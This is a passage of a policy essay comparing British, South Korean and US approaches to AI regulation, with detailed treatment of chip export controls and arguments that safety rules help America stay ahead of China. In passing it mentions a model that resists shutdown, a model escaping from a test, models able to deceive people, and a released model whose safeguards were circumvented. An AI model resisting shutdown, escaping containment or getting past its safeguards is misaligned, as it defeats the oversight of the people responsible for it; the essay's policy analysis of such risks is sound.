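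There is more evidence of worry about the United States. Britain joined Washington in refusing to sign the Paris declaration on 11 February 2025, although its spokesman denied that the decision was about the US. Three days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would not work on bias or free speech, subjects that Vance had attacked in Paris. The institute continued its work on frontier risks. In *AI Report Card Update!* (2026), Rupam Davé of the law firm Lewis Silkin suspects that the legislation is missing because of a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation made other governments more cautious. Davé offers no inside account.

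Britain also depends on American companies for its main source of knowledge about frontier models. AISI tests the models before release under voluntary agreements, and Narayan told Reuters that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers. The Foreign Secretary told the UN Security Council in September that AISI works "hand in glove with the United States", according to FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A law could turn this access into a legal right. Ministers may worry that they would lose the cooperation they already have if they tried to pass one, though none has said so publicly.

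Fear of displeasing Trump cannot fully explain the delay, because the draft bill was already late when he took office in January 2025. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in 2026, has openly called for the international guardrails that Trump rejects, but he hasn't introduced a frontier AI bill either. However, a speech about guardrails does less harm to Britain's relations with Washington than fining an American company would.

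The race argument may still have contributed indirectly to the British delay. The Trump administration opposes foreign regulation of American AI companies partly because it wants them to beat China. If British ministers postponed the bill to please Washington, American fear of China influenced their decision even though they did not share that fear.

### Parliament asks for a law

Two parliamentary committees have since called for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, argues that existing law leaves people harmed by AI without a reliable remedy. Many regulators cover parts of the problem, but none coordinates them. People often do not know that an AI system influenced a decision about them, and the companies that build the systems can pass liability on to less powerful customers, who are less able to find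 the faults.

The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places, so its bill would cover far more than Labour originally promised. On growth, it says none of this need compromise the use of AI "where it can be done safely". That qualification leaves open how much a particular duty would cost.

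The government's reply did not commit to a bill or a regulator, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Ministers have preferred to let existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", in the words of Lord Wood's answer, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A regulator that waits until a bank or hospital uses a model has little power over how the developer trained it, or over an accident in the developer's laboratory.

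*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went further on frontier models. It identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reports and of any power to stop a dangerous release. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Opponents could use the race argument against these powers.

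The business committee answers that people and companies will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. It also acknowledges that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep an unsafe product off the British market, but it would struggle to stop a training run in California or recall an open-weight model from China.

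That problem has become the government's main argument for international rules. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island". According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement.

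Burnham set out the international plan on 30 November. He wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
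- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A domestic bill could contain most of these duties, but he promised to pass only the cyber security bill. That bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but would not require a developer to report that its own model had escaped from a test.

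An agreement among the G20 would satisfy the strict form of the race argument, because the United States and China are both members. But WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Burnham is aiming for a summit in November 2027 and that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. If Britain waits for Washington's agreement before regulating, Trump can delay the British law without making any argument about China.

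### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines industrial policy with safety duties. Legislators passed it almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its first article lists its aims as protecting people's rights and dignity, improving their lives and strengthening national competitiveness. Much of the text supports the industry through provisions on research, training data, data centres, skilled workers and small companies.

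Article 32 sets out the safety duties for the largest models. A company whose system exceeds a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the government. The government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The duties apply only if the system also meets criteria for how advanced and how risky it is. Other articles require companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and place extra duties on "high-impact" uses in areas such as health care and hiring. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

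South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The government can fine a company that skips its risk assessment only if the company disobeys an order to correct the breach. The science ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties are legally binding, but the fine is too small to deter a company that spends billions of dollars on AI, which would care more about bad publicity and a government order.

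When the law took effect, the ministry said no model yet met the conditions for the Article 32 duties. That may have changed during 2026 as American companies trained larger models. The threshold was initially of little concern to South Korean developers because their models were well below it.

Both sides of the Korean debate appealed to competition. The government presented the law as a step towards making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, behind the United States and China. Start-ups complained of vague definitions and of paperwork that would burden them more than large companies. In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a member of the Democratic Party, proposed postponing the regulatory duties for three years so that support for the industry would come first. The duties took effect on schedule, though the grace period gave companies part of the relief they wanted. China was one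 of several competitors in this debate, and the general aim was to catch up.

### Why the results differed

Timing probably helped South Korea, whose Assembly passed its law less than four weeks before Trump returned to office. Opponents then needed a new majority to repeal or postpone it, while opponents of the British bill only needed ministers to keep waiting. Labour published no draft in the roughly six months between its election and Trump's inauguration.

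Putting industrial support and safety duties in one law also made the duties harder to reject, because legislators could not vote against them without also voting against help for Korean companies. The British government can support the industry without a frontier bill. The Chancellor's autumn package included money for chip design in Edinburgh and an AI centre in Manchester, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). A British frontier bill would therefore have imposed duties on companies and given them little in return.

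Dependence on the United States only partly explains why Britain postponed its bill while South Korea kept its law. South Korea relies on American troops and Nvidia's chips, and in November 2025 it promised Washington that its rules for digital services would not discriminate against American companies, but it still kept its AI law. Britain could lose AISI's early access to American models, but the two countries differ more in what each government asked of developers. South Korea's duties initially covered no frontier model and carried only a tiny fine after a one-year grace period, so Washington and the companies had little reason to fight them. The British business committee wants a regulator that can halt training, and a government that proposed such a law would face much more resistance than Seoul did.

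## Chip export controls: binding rules made because of the rivalry

American officials have cited China as a reason to regulate AI chips, unlike the politicians and companies in the earlier cases, who cited it as a reason not to regulate. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence from the US government to sell the best AI chips to China, and anyone who deliberately ships them without one can go to prison. These export controls are unilateral binding rules on some of America's most valuable companies, so rivalry with China does not make such rules impossible. But the controls restrict who gets computing power, not how developers build and test their models. The White House also relaxed them in 2025 while bargaining with Beijing over trade.

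### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of goods, software and technology whose export it controls. An AI chip is on the list if its performance exceeds a set limit. Whether a company needs a licence to sell a listed chip depends on the chip's destination, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

The company's application must state the combined computing power of the chips and include a purchase order. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. In October 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of denial for China, which means officials refuse a licence unless they see a good reason to grant it. They start from a presumption of approval for many other countries, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And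 Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains.

The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Since 2023 they have applied anywhere in the world if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS can restrict a particular buyer by putting it on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell it goods that other customers can buy without one. In October 2023 BIS added 13 organisations involved in AI to the list and restricted foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, from supplying them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

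Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Without proving intent, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. An illegal sale of $100 million in chips could therefore cost the seller $200 million, 200 times California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

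### Why 12 million means about 750 chips

BIS measures chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works with. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and this step makes up most of the computation in AI models. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations.

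Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it does about half as many, which gives the same TPP. That is more than three times 4,800, the TPP at which the strictest controls apply.

Since November 2026 BIS has also set a limit of 12 million on the combined TPP that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same number for the H100 and 334 for Nvidia's newer B200. Press reports such as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) round the H100 figure to "about 750".

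This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier AI. Even at their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need more than two years to complete the 10^26 operations at which the Californian and New York safety laws begin to apply. Chips run well below their maximum speed in practice, so a real training run would take even longer. The export rules therefore apply at a far smaller scale of computing than the safety laws do.

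### From October 2022 to the control on model weights

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained their purpose in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), writing that China wanted AI models to help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It also cited concerns about weapons of mass destruction and surveillance. These reasons differ from a wish to keep American companies ahead in AI, and some would apply even if nobody thought of AI as a race.

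Companies made many of the same objections to the chip controls that they later made to safety laws. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the rules affected tens of millions of parts and products, each of which needed marking, analysis or other handling, and that compliance costs would rise dramatically. A member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American goods. BIS officials replied that they shared the concern about unilateral controls putting American companies at a disadvantage. They simplified some provisions but kept the controls.

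Others asked for more time to prepare. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers. It feared that delaying the rule would give China time to catch up, which is what opponents of safety laws say regulation does. BIS therefore issued the 2022 rule without first publishing a proposal, and took comments afterwards.

The first version of the controls required a licence only for chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips quickly, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from its criteria and added a limit on performance density (processing performance relative to chip size) to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other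 countries after finding that Chinese buyers were getting chips through them. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a legal analysis, concluded that the main concern was now American leadership in AI, although BIS still stressed China's military.

The most ambitious rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came in the last week of the Biden administration. Usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, but companies from 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could generally buy them without one if they certified that they met certain conditions. The strict limits on China stayed. Most other countries received allocations for 2025 to 2027, and any single buyer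 there could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. American cloud companies could get a general permit to build data centres around the world, but they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

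The Diffusion Rule also contained the first export control on AI models themselves. It covered model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. A developer would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would have had to meet security conditions if it stored them in riskier places. BIS explained that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. Customers abroad could still use the model over the internet.

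This was the closest export law came to a frontier safety rule. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials listed among its benefits time for the "development of safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights spread around the world. But the rule did not require anyone to test a model. It also exempted models with published weights, in line with BIS's general practice, so a company could have avoided the control by publishing its weights, which would have made them available to China too.

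Companies never had to comply with the rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed a chip called the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a second, lower category of controls can begin. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The company warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges for chips and orders it could no longer use.

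Three months later the administration said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. That deal must have concerned the H20, although Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) links the 15% share to the more powerful H200, because the administration did not allow H200 sales to China until December.

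Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months before the December decision. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20. The government had blocked the H20 only eight months before it allowed the H200. BIS's terms, set out in January 2026, included a third-party review of the chips and a limit based on Nvidia's sales to American customers. Trump also wanted a 25% fee.

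In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Newsmax reported that negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill after the White House objected. The bill still put into law limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and other technologies, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

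By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. The number of approvals therefore indicates how far the administration was willing to loosen the controls, rather than how much computing power China gained.

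### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that cannot buy H100 chips can rent access to them in data centres abroad. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. The National Law Review attributes this mainly to data centres that sold computing power to customers in China, and partly to smuggling. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service and not an export, because nothing crossed a border.

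On 16 November 2026 BIS reversed that advice in a rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP. For example, if a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the chip supplier needs a licence. If the data centre rents out 700, the total is 11.1 million and the new rule does not require one.

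Even below 12 million, a supplier may need a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS bases this on the 2023 rule, which covers chips exported "for" a Chinese company. BIS claims the rule has always meant this and tells companies that broke it to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Companies that relied on the old advice about renting may have broken the law without knowing it.

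The supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

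A separate part of the rule requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the reports must contain, including the buyer and its ultimate parent, the destination, the number of chips and their TPP.

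The same rule formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule and its control on model weights. BIS thus expanded its controls on computing power while dropping its only rule about frontier models.

The legal basis for the new rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, which Congress had not passed, that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. BIS also described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A court could still decide that BIS's power to regulate chip sales does not cover selling remote access to chips.

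### What the controls have done to China

The controls probably account for part of America's seven- to 16-fold advantage in computing power, but American companies have also spent heavily on data centres and would have had an advantage without the controls. At the end of 2026 the American lead in models was still close to its average since 2023, so the controls have not visibly lengthened it. They may have kept it from shrinking, but nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have done with unlimited American chips.

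Smuggling chips and renting remote access to them both weaken the export controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December that members of both parties had worried for months about smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the same hearing that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Neither man said how many chips had reached China, and without that number it is hard to tell how much smuggling weakens the controls.

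China is also making more chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes further controls. Chip counts measure computing power only roughly, since one chip can be several times as fast as another. But growth of up to 90% in a year suggests that the controls on chipmaking equipment have not stopped Huawei from expanding production.

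### Nvidia's case and the reply

Huang uses the race with China to argue for selling more chips abroad. He told the committee that America "must win the global AI competition" and that it benefits when other countries build their AI systems on American technology. The former congressman explains the reasoning in Townhall. A customer who chooses a chip also tends to adopt its software and services, and is then hard to win back. If American companies are barred from selling to China, Chinese buyers turn to Huawei, which gains the money and experience to make better chips. American chipmakers also lose revenue they would have spent on research. He compares the controls to the 1998 American restrictions on satellite exports, which he voted for and now regrets.

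Huawei's growth is consistent with this argument, but the timing weakens it. Huawei's shipments rose in the first half of 2026, after Washington had agreed to allow H200 sales. A defender of Nvidia can reasonably reply that the damage was already done, or that permission has little effect until chips arrive. But Beijing also has its own reasons to build up Huawei, whatever Washington sells. A government that fears being cut off will want its own supply even when it can import, and Xi had urged officials to master advanced chips in April 2025, before the administration lifted its block on the H20.

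The approvals also show that Chinese companies still want American chips. A licence application requires a purchase order, though the order can be conditional on approval, and the approved orders were for about one and a half times as many chips as Huawei shipped in six months. Chinese companies would have had less reason to place those orders if Huawei's chips were already good and plentiful enough.

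Which side is right depends partly on what one thinks the race is about. If it is a decades-long contest for markets, losing Chinese customers and strengthening Huawei could be a serious mistake. If the next two or three years of AI research will be decisive, a Chinese laboratory with several hundred thousand more H200s is the greater danger, and Huawei's position in 2035 hardly matters. Amodei expects powerful AI soon and therefore wants strict controls, while Huang, who sells chips, stresses the market. Sacks has cited America's short lead as a reason to oppose safety rules, but he has also fought a bill to restrict chip sales. Newsmax reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to Trump but that his own advice was "the opposite".

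### The Nvidia affair and the defence bill

In late October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that Jensen Huang admitted an affair with her and resigned on 12 November, but that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. He told the Senate that he had not believed she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he had never given her confidential information. China's foreign ministry called the espionage claims unfounded.

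The scandal drew attention to how the government had enforced its rules. Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed the proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, by which time Huang was back in his job, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

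Congress was already considering three bills on chip exports. Senators had moved in July to add all three to the yearly defence bill, the NDAA, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

| Bill | Sponsors include | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast; Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Require notice to Congress before advanced chips go to China, as for large arms sales; a revised version would ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them |
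| Chip Security Act | Representatives Bill Huizenga (Republican) and Bill Foster (Democrat) | Require security features on some chips, such as location tracking, to reveal smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Senator Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, with wider American controls if they refuse |

The chip industry objects most strongly to the security features, which the Semiconductor Industry Association calls "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". AI developers make the same kind of complaint about safety tests, but fewer politicians accept it from chipmakers. The Senate's version of the defence bill contains all three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In November, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who expects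 to succeed him in January, supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

The White House had not endorsed the measures by mid-November, but its officials had added provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act and given technical advice on the MATCH Act. In January Sacks had attacked OVERWATCH as an attempt to limit Trump's authority, so the administration had moved some way towards Congress. On 3 December lawmakers were still negotiating. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its money for the military. But the White House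 can also get a provision removed before the bill reaches the president, as it did with the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

### What kind of rule the rivalry produces

Chip controls disprove the broadest version of the claim that rivalry rules out regulation. Two presidents from different parties have imposed them on American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Nvidia expected to lose billions of dollars when the government blocked the H20 chip. Scott opened the December hearing by saying that "losing this race is not an option", and used this to demand stricter enforcement. Warren, who wants to rein in AI development at home, agreed with him about China.

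Chip export controls do not slow American AI developers. Nvidia loses sales and data centre companies spend money checking their customers, but OpenAI and Anthropic can keep training models at the same speed. They may also find chips easier to buy if Nvidia has fewer customers. A politician who wants to protect the American lead can therefore consistently support chip controls and oppose a compulsory safety test. The controls show that Congress and the president will accept heavy costs to companies to protect the lead, but they are poor evidence that either would accept a rule that shortens it.

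The chip controls reflect that purpose by restricting who can have the chips. A company can obey all of them and still train a model that resists shutdown or helps to build a weapon. BIS asks who a data centre's customers are, but not what precautions they take.

The controls have also been easier to relax than a statute would be. BIS can change its rules without Congress, which let it act quickly in 2022 and again in November 2026, but also let the administration allow H20 sales in exchange for magnets. China's military had not become any less worrying between April and July 2025. Race arguments also helped loosen the controls, since Huang and Sacks both argued that America would win by selling its technology. Rivalry with China was the reason for the rules, but it did not protect them from lobbying or from a president who wanted a trade deal. This is why the OVERWATCH Act's sponsors want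 to give Congress a say.

The timing of the November rule may have other explanations. BIS released it four days after Huang resigned and less than two weeks after the election, when Democrats were promising investigations. Lawyers had been expecting a rule on remote access for some time, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content.

### Machinery that safety rules could use

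The export rules have given the government tools for supervising computing power that no AI safety law has yet provided. TPP is an official measure of chip performance that companies already have to calculate and report. An inspector could use the number of chips in a data centre, their TPP and how long a customer used them to estimate the largest training run that customer could have carried out. A regulator could use this estimate to find developers who had passed 10^26 operations without reporting it. State laws depend mostly on developers to identify themselves.

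Customer checks would help in the same way. Data centres that want controlled chips must now know who rents their computing power and who ultimately owns those customers. A safety law could require them to also ask whether a customer training a model above the threshold has published its safety plan. BIS learns from the monthly reports where large numbers of chips go in the five countries, and location tracking under the Chip Security Act would let it check whether they are still there. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify the location of its chips, and has developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Other governments are collecting similar information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use.

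Export licences can carry conditions, so BIS could in principle allow chips to go to a foreign data centre only if developers there secure their model weights or report serious accidents. The Diffusion Rule, which the current administration has just cancelled, would have set similar conditions for security against theft. Its text could still serve as a draft for a new rule.

The November rule's largest gap is that it does not cover data centres in the United States, where American companies train most of their frontier models. A chip that stays in the country has not been exported. As written, the rule does not even stop a Chinese company from renting H100s in Texas. BIS would need a new law from Congress to demand the same reports from American data centres, and the doubts about its authority over foreign data centres suggest that it should not try without one. Opponents would also raise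 the race argument against such a law, but the argument would be weak because a data centre can report its customers and chips without interrupting a training run.

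## Safety rules presented as ways to win the competition

Chip controls leave American AI companies free to train and release models as they like. Some supporters of safety rules cite the rivalry with China as a reason to regulate those companies as well. They accept that the United States should stay ahead, and argue that careful rules would help it do so. Their arguments concern copying by Chinese companies, the trust of customers and allies, the damage an accident would do, and the time a lead gives for safety work.

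### Laboratories that China can copy

Chinese developers owe part of their progress to American ones. They can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), steal model weights, or adopt research methods that others have tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind someone else to save effort.

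The article draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how models have improved with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about seven months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. The evidence for this is thin, because few experiments show how much a model gains from distillation.

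If the estimate is roughly right, America is losing months of its lead through poor security at its laboratories, and a law requiring them to protect their models would recover some of that time. Some writers go further and argue that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), an analysis first published in The Conversation, uses an image from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which America is a speedboat and China is the water skier behind it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues the same, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

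The weakest step is the assumption that China could do little without American models. A Chinese laboratory with enough chips and good researchers could overtake the American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations of their own.

Copying is also hard to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this and other defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. A customer who uses a model to write software has to see the code and the actions the model takes, and can train another model on those. Chinese companies seem to have copied most in programming. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign by Alibaba,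 aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Better security at a laboratory would protect its weights, but would not stop a customer in China from using the model through a reseller.

### Customers, allies and accidents

The Chinese dissident Jianli Yang argued in 2025 that the United States could not win the AI race without trust. He saw the race as a contest over whose values AI systems would reflect, and wanted the federal government to both promote and regulate AI. On this view, a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia would choose an American model partly because American law required its developer to test it.

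Buyers have so far shown little sign of favoring safer models. Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China was competing to reach as many users as possible by offering free models that were good enough for many purposes and undercut American services. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones. Developers used Chinese models even though government testers found weak safeguards in some of the leading ones. Hospitals, banks and allied governments may be more careful than software developers, but Yang's argument needs evidence that they would pay more for a safer model.

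An accident could set the leader back more than a safety rule would. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay on American AI policy, argues that regulation prevents disasters and so keeps public support for a technology. Its example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, after which Japan shut down all its reactors. A comparable AI disaster in the United States might lead Congress to stop frontier development for far longer than a safety test would have taken.

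In a small-scale example from June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access to the model, apparently because someone had found ways around its safeguards. Thorough testing before release might have spared Anthropic the interruption, though the government never fully explained its reasons.

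But the accident argument depends on which country has the accident. If a Chinese laboratory caused the first disaster, China might be the one to stop. A disaster in America would help China only if China kept developing AI, as it did with nuclear power after Fukushima, when it paused approvals of new reactors and then resumed them. The Hugging Face attack led to calls for a slowdown, but the American lead did not visibly shrink, contrary to what the argument predicts.

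### A lead as time for safety

Amodei has made the most developed case that a country can use its lead to work on safety. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", because he feared a race between equally matched countries. If the two are level, a one-month delay puts the more careful country behind, but a country with a year's lead can spend several months on tests and repairs and still be ahead. Anthropic likewise argued for a commanding lead through chip controls and limits on distillation in its scenarios for US-China competition in 2028.

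Amodei also argues that the time would be more useful now than in 2023. A pause then would have achieved little, he writes, because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could not have studied those dangers in them. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

The Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-to-1 advantage in computing power gives America a 13-month lead shows roughly how export controls on chips could offset a domestic slowdown. An advantage of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, each adds a little over three months. A law that halved the computing power American developers could use would then shorten their lead by about three months, and export controls that halved China's computing power would add them back.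 If both happened, the ratio would still be 16 to 1, and both countries would develop AI more slowly.

An American limit could take effect at once, but chips already in China would keep working and Huawei would keep making more. A complete halt would also be much harder to offset than a limit on computing power. Even if an end to copying immediately restored the whole lead of 13 to 14 months, a one-year halt would use up nearly all of it, and a two-year halt would put China about ten months ahead. The real result would be worse for the United States, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned.

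ChinaTalk suggests that a rule that delayed only the release of new models might hardly change the gap between the best American and Chinese models, because if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

Chinese experts expect Washington to combine a slowdown at home with restrictions on China, according to *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, an Economist article of December 2026 carried by the Hindustan Times. They reason that if American politicians slow their own companies, they will have to slow Chinese ones too, or their opponents will accuse them of handing China a victory. Chinese officials say publicly that the country has no interest in importing American chips, but analysts admit privately that its AI companies would suffer greatly without them, whether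 the chips are in China or in rented data centres elsewhere in Asia. The article gives no names or figures, but these analysts had no obvious reason to exaggerate China's weakness.

Chinese commentators see the combination as a way to contain China. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik and relaying interviews from *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua as saying that "No company will actually slow down". He thinks each company wants the others to slow down while it keeps running.

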